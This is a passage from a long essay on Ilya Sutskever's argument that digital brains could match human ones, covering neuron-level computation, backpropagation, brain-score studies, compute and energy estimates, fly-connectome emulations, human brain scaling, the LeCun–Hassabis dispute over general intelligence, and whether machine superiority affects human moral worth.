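A critic in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* finds the argument extremely dubious because it treats an artificial neuron as computationally equal to a biological one. The objection is correct, but it weakens the conclusion less than it might seem to. If imitating a neuron takes eight layers, imitating ten in a row takes eighty, and GPT-3 already had 96. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind made the reverse conversion for Quanta Magazine, suggesting that a 50-layer image-classification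 network might correspond to ten real neurons. Width is a larger problem, because if every neuron needs its own thousand units, the network has to be about a thousand times bigger than a simple count of neurons suggests, and costs correspondingly more.

Sutskever has since allowed that human neurons may "do more compute than we think". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that if this plays an important role, "things might be more difficult" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was discussing why people learn so much better than models, and he still thought the human example proved that better learning was possible.

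The argument has two other limits. First, it covers only what people do at a glance. In the NeurIPS talk, Sutskever linked the tenth of a second to intuition and treated reasoning separately, as something that makes a system less predictable, according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*. A chatbot can partly get round this limit because it runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so a long answer gives it many more steps. Second, even if a good setting of the weights exists, training may not find it.

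### How errors change the weights

Artificial networks learn their weights by backpropagation, and a small example shows why neuroscientists doubt that brains use it. An input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, which produces 0.5. That value passes through a weight of 2 to the output, which is 1. If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1.

The correction to the second weight is the shortfall times the incoming signal, or 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The first weight is further from the output, so backpropagation first calculates the hidden unit's share of the error. Because the second weight is 2, any change in the hidden unit has twice the effect at the output, and its share of the error is 1 × 2 = 2. Multiplying this by the input, which is 1, gives a correction of 2 for the first weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises from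 1 to 1.435.

To correct the first weight, the computer had to use the value of the second, which a program can look up. In the brain, there is no obvious way for the strength of a synapse further along the path to affect changes in an earlier one, since a nerve pulse normally travels down the axon in one direction. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, pressed objections of this kind in 1989. The learning rules neuroscientists know best are more local. A synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, while chemicals such as dopamine signal to a whole region that something went better or worse than expected.

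Brains may still do something like backpropagation. In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights, and their networks still learned because the forward weights gradually adapted to the random ones. The method did well on easy problems such as reading handwritten digits, but in its basic form it did poorly on large collections of photographs. The cortex also has many connections from later areas to earlier ones. In some theories these carry error signals, but experiments have not yet established that they do. In the abstract for his keynote *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), Hinton promised only to "speculate" on how a brain could implement something like a transformer.

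Artificial networks and brains also differ in when they learn. A person's synapses keep changing throughout life, whereas developers usually stop changing a chatbot's weights before they release it. Anything a user tells the chatbot stays in the text it is processing, or in notes that other software stores, and does not change the weights.

### Predicting brain scans from language models

Two systems with different parts and different ways of learning could still process language alike. Researchers test this by trying to predict brain activity from a language model. Volunteers read sentences in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers run the same sentences through the model and record one layer's outputs. For each voxel, they find the weighted sum of those outputs that best fits the scans,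 then test how well it predicts scans they had set aside. The accuracy of these predictions is the model's brain score.

An influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way. The best was GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3. In one set of scans, it accounted for 100% of the explainable variation, meaning everything except noise. They took this as evidence that the brain, too, may be set up to predict the next word. Even untrained networks with random weights did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that something in the transformer's design was brain-like.

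Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data and found a flaw in the test. Brain scans change slowly, so the scans for two neighbouring sentences look similar whatever the sentences mean. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test data, which often put one neighbour in each. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only information about which scans came close together in the same passage, and nothing about the language. On the shuffled data, it predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 82% and 63% of what GPT2-XL could explain in the main dataset's two experiments.

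They then held back whole passages, which removes this shortcut. The length of a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of the untrained network's success in one experiment and 100% in the other. For the trained network, they added a static vector for each word, a list of numbers that stays the same wherever the word appears. Length, position and these vectors together accounted for 81% and 90% of GPT2-XL's success, although they contain almost no information about how words combine. Adding the sense of each word and the grammar of each sentence raised the figures to 90% and 98%.

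The success was also modest. On the fairer test, GPT2-XL predicted between 3% and 4% of the variation in the scans, before any correction for noise. In a second dataset, from electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of what the model explained. In a third dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets are small, and a model's grasp of context might explain more in studies with many more hours of scans per person. There is some evidence that context explains part of the match between models and brains. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (Merlin, 2022) altered popular language models in two ways and compared the results to separate different kinds of information. It found that improvements in the match with the brain came from more than better next-word prediction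 and knowledge of individual words.

Later work has also found that word position matters. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares models with and without explicit information about word order, and reports that this information is key to the match with brain activity, especially in models like GPT that see only the preceding words. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) calculated how much each earlier word contributed to a model's next prediction, and used these contributions to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. The contributions explained activity that sound and the rate of speech did not. But the contributions calculated for the final layer, which matched activity across much of the cortex, mostly reflected the words' positions.

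A language model and a brain that handle the same sentences will have some things in common for that reason alone. The reading on a quartz watch can be predicted almost perfectly from a pendulum clock, although their mechanisms have very little in common. Similarly, brain scores, which measure how well a model's internal activity predicts brain activity, are better evidence that both systems respond to the same features of language than that they process those features in the same way.

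### Counting the brain's operations

If the parts are so different, one can still ask whether computers have as much raw computing power as a brain. The usual estimate begins with the roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. Neurons in the cortex fire about once a second on average, with wide variation, so about 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs between one and ten arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is

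10¹⁴ synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 to 10 operations = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed several ways to estimate the brain's computing power and settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a chip from 2025, performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at its lowest precision. By the simple estimate, that is 15 to 150 times as many as the brain performs.

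Other assumptions give very different answers. The seven-layer imitation of one rat neuron has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. Each parameter takes about two operations per prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and the network has to make a thousand predictions a second, so imitating one neuron takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Imitating 86 billion neurons would take about 1.6 × 10²¹, or 100,000 of the same chips. This is surely too high, because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few inputs, and nobody knows whether tasks need such precision. The two estimates differ by a factor of a million or more, though both start from respectable neuroscience.

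Memory is a separate constraint. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain in real time takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes. Storing even one byte per synapse of a human brain would take about 350 of these chips, and moving data among them would slow the simulation.

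These figures concern the fourth premise of Sutskever's argument, which is about resources. They do not show that a computer can do what a brain does, and they do not bear on the fifth premise, because a fast enough chip still needs the right program. They are also not firm minimums, since an AI system may use more direct methods than the brain's.

### Energy, copying and experience

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one Blackwell Ultra GPU can draw 1,400. The energy gap is even larger for training. A widely cited estimate for GPT-3 is 1,287 megawatt-hours, whereas a brain uses about 3.5 in its first twenty years. A child has heard about 100 million words by the early teens, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly two thousand times as much language, and later models trained on far more. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a fifteen-year-old has had a "tiny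 fraction" of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. Why people generalise so well from so little data is a question about intelligence as well as hardware. However, the comparison leaves out everything children see and touch, and whatever evolution has built into them.

A big advantage of digital systems is that anyone with the file of weights can copy them exactly. A company pays for training once and can then run the result on thousands of machines. The copies can also learn from different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to put what they know into words to share it. At about 40 bits a second, a common estimate for speech, reading out GPT-3's weights would take over 2,000 years, even at two bytes each. Reading out a person's synaptic strengths wouldn't help the listener either, because they wouldn't work in another person's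 brain.

This is the main reason Hinton concluded in 2023 that digital intelligence may be a different and better form of intelligence than the biological kind. He had spent much of his career assuming that making networks more like brains would improve them. In interviews that spring, he compared a set of identical models to a crowd of people who all instantly knew whatever any one of them had learned. He also suspected that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because models with about a trillion connections seemed to hold far more facts than a person does with a hundred trillion.

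Hinton seems right that copying makes digital systems better at spreading knowledge. His point about the algorithm is weaker, because fitting a vast amount of text into relatively few connections is different from learning a lot from a little experience, which people still do far better.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also thinks the two kinds of mind differ. In October 2025 he said that AI companies are building ghosts, not animals. Evolution gives an animal abilities before it learns anything, so a newborn zebra can run within hours. A language model did not evolve and has no body to keep alive. It starts by imitating documents that people have put online, so its output resembles what people write. On this view, because different pressures shaped models and animals, a model with one ability may lack others that accompany it in a person or a dog. The phrase "digital brain"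 encourages people to expect those abilities together.

### Copying a brain cell by cell

Some researchers are trying to build literal digital brains. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. By these definitions, chatbots only simulate human writers. In the paper's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing.

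An emulation needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them through an electron microscope, use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and correct the errors by hand. The first connectome, in 1986, was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and it cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish has cut the cost to around $100 per neuron. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest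 human fragment is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells by the time of the 2025 report.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or what electrical properties the cells have. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in a model of a fly's brain by giving every neuron the same settings and setting the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant, which they tuned by trial and error. The model still predicted how some of the circuits for feeding and grooming work, so the wiring alone carries a good deal of information. But the model uses integrate-and-fire neurons, the simplified kind that Beniaguev and colleagues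 could imitate with one artificial unit.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of this model controlling a simulated fly, which walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, but its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends signals from the virtual body to sensory neurons in the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Those few determine things like speed and turning, while separate controllers, which the engineers trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The engineers also chose by hand how strongly a neuron's firing affects a movement. What the simulated fly sees has hardly any influence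 on what it does.

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues replied two weeks later with what they called a digital sphinx. They attached the connectome of the worm to the body of the fly and used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated between them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the fly walked, although worms have no legs. Lifelike walking is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, since the trained network can generate most of the movement. One reviewer of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, says its main purpose is to dispel Eon's claims. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". When enthusiasts had the new male connectome playing video games that September, Mineault found similar shortcuts.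 The demonstration that gave his article its title had learned one song and made little use of what was on the screen.

The main obstacle for these models is a lack of data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the larger report. More computing power would not fix them. Researchers need recordings of living neurons to fill in what the map omits, but nobody has recorded over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, not even in the worm. The summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less per project. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists now expect the human brain to be emulated eventually, but probably not for a few decades.

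## Whether human intelligence is unremarkable

Someone who calls human intelligence unremarkable may mean that engineers can reproduce it, that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, that human ability is far below the highest possible, or that people are specialists whose intelligence is not general. Sutskever's argument that digital brains could do everything people do leads directly to the first claim and gives some support to the third. It has little bearing on how a human brain compares with an ape's, or on whether people are generalists.

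If the five premises of that argument are true, people can build machines with human abilities. Human intelligence would then not depend on anything a machine must lack, such as an immaterial soul or the quantum processes that Penrose sought. That conclusion is substantial, but it doesn't mean that intelligence is simple or easy to obtain. People already reproduce human intelligence by having children, and nobody considers it less remarkable for that reason.

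It also matters how engineers make the copy. A chatbot learns most of its abilities from text people wrote, so its exam results partly reflect how much earlier generations worked out and wrote down. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, relied less on human knowledge. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and beat the best existing programs, but its programmers still supplied the rules and specified what counted as winning.

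### Counting neurons

Textbooks used to present the human brain as an exception among mammals, with 100 billion neurons, ten times as many supporting cells, and an oversized cortex. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Her group had found a quick way to count cells by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining them with a marker for neurons, and counting small samples under a microscope. In four men's brains, they found an average of 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells.

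The argument for calling this ordinary rests on how brains grow from species to species. Larger rodents have larger neurons, so their brains gain weight much faster than they gain neurons. By Herculano-Houzel's estimate, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay roughly the same size, so a brain with twice as many weighs about twice as much, and the human brain weighs what a primate brain with its number of neurons should. Her group concluded in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain is "not extraordinary within primates", but that its total number of neurons is remarkable. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*

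Elephants seem to fit this account even though their brains are about three times as large as ours, because they have fewer neurons in the cortex. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, held 97.5% of them, and the cortex held fewer than 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel therefore attributes our advantage to having more cortical neurons than any other species. The long-finned pilot whale may have more, however. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that it has some 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex.

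The human figures are also shakier than their fame suggests. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that an average from four brains has a wide margin of error. The four counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and for such a small sample the usual 95% interval is

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 = 86.1 ± 13 billion,

or about 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody knows why the results differ. Counts of the cortex alone vary even more, with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion in the three studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews. Still, the lowest of Goriely's nine counts, about 62 billion, is nearly twice the estimate for a gorilla. People almost certainly have more neurons than any other primate, but it is less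 certain that they have exactly as many as the primate pattern predicts.

The human brain looks unusually large relative to body size. An often-repeated result puts it only 10% heavier than expected for a primate with a human's body weight, but Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, explain why this is misleading. The calculation included humans among the species used to set the expectation, and an extreme species pulls the expected value towards its own. It also treated related species as independent, although they share many traits through common descent. When Miller and colleagues accounted for these relationships, they found that brain size relative to body size shifted when human ancestors split from other apes, and again when humans and Neanderthals split from earlier relatives. In their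 data, female *Homo erectus* and modern women both weighed 57 kilograms, but average brain volume was 969 millilitres for *Homo erectus* and 1,478 millilitres for modern humans.

They agree with Herculano-Houzel that the human neocortex is not exceptionally large relative to the rest of the brain. Other researchers disagree. According to *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, the human neocortex is 35% larger than predicted for a primate with a brain that size. The prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, makes up 28.5% of the neocortex in humans and 11.3% in macaques. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* accepts that the human neocortex as a whole scales as expected for a primate, but gives a similar prefrontal share for humans and only 17% for chimpanzees. The evidence therefore favours the view that the human brain is made of ordinary primate parts,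 with unusually many of them for the size of the body and perhaps an unusually large prefrontal share.

The digital-brain argument does not depend on whether the human brain is unusual, because a computer could copy an unusual brain as well as an ordinary one. But in his 2024 NeurIPS talk, Sutskever showed a chart on which brain size increases more steeply with body size among human ancestors than among other mammals, and he took it as a precedent for finding a new way to scale AI. Herculano-Houzel's work suggests a simpler lesson, that roughly tripling the number of neurons in an ape's brain, without much change in its parts, can make a huge difference to what the animal does. If so, there is no obvious reason for the benefits of adding neurons to stop at the human count of 86 billion.

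### The village idiot and Einstein

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, drew the best-known picture of how much further intelligence might go. It shows intelligence as a line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee well before a village idiot and Einstein, who are at almost the same point. The line continues far beyond them. People tend to imagine a shorter line, with the village idiot near one end and Einstein near the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The picture suggests that AI could spend decades below human level and then pass through the whole human range very quickly.

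The usual objection is that nobody can rank every animal, person and program on a single scale. A calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* answers with a parody about machines larger than people. Size could mean height, weight or volume, and people differ in all three, but a container ship is still larger than a person. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make much the same reply in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, but add that animal intelligence isn't either, and humans still far outdo chimpanzees. A commenter on the AGI Friday post accepts that AI could be dangerous but expects even very capable systems to keep some glaring weaknesses, though they may learn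 to work around them, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room.

The parody shows that a machine can surpass people overall without beating them on every measure. It doesn't show that the human band is narrow, because the line has no units. Chess does have a rating scale, and the human band there was wide. After a program beat a weak amateur in a tournament game in 1967, engineers took another thirty years to build one, Deep Blue, that could beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

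The limits on human brains are better evidence that greater intelligence is possible. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, the adult brain has to run on very little power, and neurons are slow. Herculano-Houzel's group suspects that a shortage of energy capped the number of neurons in other apes, and that human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking. These constraints apply to a particular kind of animal, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped human evolution exactly where greater intelligence became impossible.

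The digital-brain argument supports the claim that computers could think faster than people. If a computer can do a mathematician's work, one a hundred times as fast can do a century of it in a year. But the argument gives no estimate of how much better the thinking itself could get, and the AI researcher François Chollet believes people are already near an upper bound.

### The dispute over general intelligence

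In December 2025, a public quarrel broke out over whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that the term is used to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess. He said people are terrible at it because good play requires exploring a vast tree of possible moves, and they lack the speed and memory. He also made the familiar point that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can.

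Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but he argued that generality is about what an architecture could learn in principle. A general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he counted human brains and the large models behind chatbots as approximately general. He thought it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, he argued, but he plays astonishingly well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

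Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), with LeCun as a co-author, presented his side of the argument at greater length two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. An educated adult can do many things, from planning a trip to threading a needle, and people can also train for almost any job, whether plumbing or medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people will of course be general if generality is defined by the range of things people do. They point out that many animals do things that people cannot do well, such as navigating by echoes.

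They use Carlsen to make the same point about standards. He may be the greatest chess player in history, but they argue that he is good only for a human, and that it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but it compares only results and ignores the resources used to get them. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. Carlsen can consider only a tiny fraction of that number, so he must get far more out of each position. By that measure, he is very good at chess and the programs that beat him are inefficient.

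Goldfeder and colleagues say their discussion of Turing machines does not confuse two kinds of intelligence, because people have neither. The first is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, which is roughly what the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter mean by universal intelligence. The second is the ability to adapt to every computable task. Even if the brain is approximately a universal computer, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider far from obvious, it has limited memory, time and attention.

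Anyone with pencil, paper and patience can follow a chess program's instructions by hand and, in principle, beat Magnus Carlsen. If the program examines a million positions for each move and needs a thousand small steps for each position, the first move takes a billion steps, or about 32 years at one step a second with no breaks. Being able to follow any program this way makes a person approximately a universal computer. A cheap laptop is one too, even if it has only ever run a spreadsheet, so this property cannot be what makes people intelligent.

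Hassabis's argument has a further gap, because he spoke of learning anything computable. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but it can't necessarily find that program from examples, as cryptographic functions show. Sutskever's argument has the same gap between its third and fifth premises.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, so they would use separate AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry. Their example to follow is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes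 of proteins.

The proposal is closer to Hassabis's position than the quarrel makes it seem. Most people would call a system general if it could learn to outdo humans at everything humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so they have no settled way to decide which tasks beyond human reach should count. They disagree with the builders of large general models about engineering, because they doubt that one model trained on everything will match a set of specialist models. But that disagreement is about the most efficient way to build a capable system, and people could be general or specialised whichever side is right.

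### Most possible tasks have no pattern

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. LeCun has illustrated this with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each carries a yes-or-no signal, there are unimaginably many ways to sort the possible patterns of signals into two classes, of which the visual system can learn hardly any.

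A smaller case, a panel with 10 switches and one lamp, makes the fraction easier to understand. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. A rule for the lamp gives "on" or "off" for each setting, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. One is "on if switch 3 is on", and another is "on if at least half the switches are on".

Nearly all the others have no pattern. A rule can be written as a table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, and a pattern is a shorter description of the same table. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions that take under 1,000 binary digits. Even if each describes a different rule, they cover at most about one in 17 million of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. For all the rest, the shortest description is nearly as long as the table.

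Nobody can learn such a rule except by memorising it. Suppose someone picks one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules at random and shows a learner the answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 settings. Those answers don't help predict the other 24, so the learner can only guess and will get about 12 right. No child, neural network or future machine could be expected to do better. If this failure counts against generality, then nothing could ever be general, and the argument shows nothing about people in particular.

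Memorising works on a small panel, because a person could write the table for any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules on a few sheets of paper and look up the answers. With a million inputs, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, too many for anything in the universe to store. So the tiny fraction reflects the limits of all physical objects, including data centres.

A fairer test would cover only rules that have a pattern. Work from Poggio Lab at MIT gives one reason to think the world is full of such rules. If a function can be computed efficiently, it can be built from simple parts that each depend on only a few inputs, and this structure makes the world learnable in principle. For example, the rule "on if an odd number of switches are on" depends on all ten switches, but it can be computed in nine small steps, each of which checks whether exactly one of two values is on.

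That rule also shows that LeCun is partly right. Anyone who knows it can apply it, but someone who saw only examples might well miss it. Flipping any single switch reverses the answer, so the answer for one setting is a poor guide to the answer for a similar one. People also struggle to multiply long numbers in their heads, so they have blind spots even for tasks with short, exact rules. Human intelligence is general in the sense that it covers an unusually wide range of tasks with patterns, compared with any other animal's. That is a more sensible meaning of the word than covering everything learnable, which human intelligence doesn't do.

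### What hunter-gatherers' brains turned out to do

Hassabis's remark about inventing chess shifts the argument from how well people perform a task to where the task came from. Chess programs play better than any person, but people made up the game, and the programs' designers took it as given. However, no individual invented chess either. An ancestor of the game was played in India by about the sixth century, it changed as it spread through Persia and the Arab world, and the queen gained its modern moves only in late fifteenth-century Europe.

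Anthropologists call it cumulative culture when people copy what others know, improve it a little and pass it on, until the result is far beyond what one person could work out in a lifetime. A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues suggests that humans differ from other apes early in life. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children scored about twice as high on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

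If much of the human advantage lies in learning from others, the gap between people and chimpanzees is weaker evidence about individual brains than Yudkowsky suggests. Nobody raised alone would have reached the moon. The invention of chess is then evidence of what brains like ours can do together over many centuries, which is remarkable but doesn't settle how clever any one of them is. This kind of collective achievement is also within reach of machines, which can already read much of what people have written and can copy what they learn exactly.

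Individuals are especially good at learning from little experience. In a conversation with Patel, Sutskever first considered the obvious explanation, that much of the learning had already happened through evolution. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, he said, but they already have excellent vision. He was fairly sure that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. Ten hours is optimistic, but even the 45 or so hours of lessons that British learners typically take is very little. Hundreds of millions of years of seeing and moving could account for skills like these.

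Mathematics and programming are different because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them reliably and from few examples. Sutskever concluded that people might "just have better machine learning, period". If he is right, the human brain has a better way of learning than AI does, as well as a large stock of inherited knowledge. That way of learning would be remarkable even in a brain made of ordinary primate parts.

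The argument is good but not conclusive. Mathematics may use much older abilities, such as judging quantities and picturing space. Teachers and textbook writers have also spent centuries finding notations and exercises that suit human learners. A child who learns long division in a few weeks benefits from that work, whereas nobody has had centuries to adapt mathematics to neural networks. Still, these factors probably don't explain the whole difference, since models have read more textbooks than any child.

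In the same interview, Sutskever said that "a human being is not an AGI", a claim similar to LeCun's but made for a different reason. He said the term "AGI" arose as a reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs, and that pre-training then encouraged people to expect a system that improves at everything at once. Humans, he argued, instead have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by learning throughout their lives. He described superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. This is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues propose, since they also use the human ability to pick up new skills as their model for AI.

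### Rank and moral worth

Some people fear that human beings would matter less if machines reproduced human intelligence and then far surpassed it. This follows only if how much a being matters depends on how intelligent it is compared with others, and few people accept this about one another. Einstein's vote counted the same as anyone else's, and a doctor who saves one patient over another for being cleverer has done something wrong. A child doesn't lose any worth when a more gifted sibling is born.

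Being copied would not make a person matter less. Identical twins begin with the same genes, and neither matters less because the other exists. If someone made a perfect digital copy of a person, the copy might have moral claims of its own, but the original could still suffer, have plans and be loved.

Intellect plays little part in many accounts of moral worth. For the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, an animal's claim to consideration rested on whether it could suffer, not whether it could reason. In much of Jewish, Christian and Muslim thought, human dignity comes from a relationship to God. On either view, a machine's superiority at chess or mathematics has no bearing on human worth.

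Other philosophers do tie worth to intellect. Aristotle used supposed differences in the capacity to reason to defend slavery, which shows the danger of ranking people this way. Immanuel Kant based dignity on the capacity to govern oneself by reason, but he thought all rational beings share this capacity, so a more rational being would not have more dignity. John Rawls later illustrated the structure of such views with a circle. Some points inside it are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. If worth depends on having a capacity above some minimum, people above that minimum have equal worth, and they would keep it even if machines had far more of the capacity.

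One difficulty is that infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities may fall below any threshold for full moral status that depends on reasoning, although most people are certain that they matter as much as anyone else. Another is that there might be a second, higher threshold that no human reaches. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that greatly enhanced beings would not have a higher moral status than ordinary people, because anyone who meets the conditions for being a person has full status. Nicholas Agar has replied that a higher status is possible even if we cannot describe what would earn it, since a mouse could not describe what sets people apart from mice. But even if a higher status is possible, intelligence might not confer it, and the existence of beings with that status wouldn't reduce what others owe us.

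Perfectionists, who hold that a good life consists partly in developing human abilities to a high degree, have more reason for concern. But they value the development of a person's own abilities, which a better machine doesn't undo. It can take away the satisfaction of being the best, which some people care about deeply. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Chess players have been in the same position since 1997, and Carlsen, who was six at the time, still took up the game.

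## What it would mean to improve intelligence apart from tasks

When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, it was clear what the program was better at. It is much harder to say what it would mean for a program or a person to become more intelligent without getting better at anything in particular. Whether this is possible depends on whether the question is about the meaning of intelligence, its causes or its value.

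A quality is independent of tasks in meaning if it can be defined without mentioning them. One can state a person's height in centimetres without mentioning anything the person does. But an explanation of physical fitness has to mention activities such as running, lifting and climbing, though it can leave out others, such as tennis.

Independence of cause concerns how something can be improved. A tennis player who spends the winter cycling will probably last longer in a five-set match, because a stronger heart helps in both sports, but cycling won't improve her serve. Intelligence would be independent of tasks in this sense if something could raise performance on many tasks without practice at them.

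Something has independence of value if more of it is worth having before anyone has a use for it. Savings are valuable to a person who has not decided what to buy, although they would be worthless if there were nothing to buy. A key that fits only one lock lacks this independence because it is worthless once the lock is gone.

A definition of intelligence makes it independent in meaning from task performance if intelligence, so defined, could rise while performance on every task stayed the same. Height is independent in this sense because a person could grow a millimetre and do everything exactly as before, but fitness is not, because someone who hasn't improved at any physical activity hasn't become fitter.

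### Spearman's general factor

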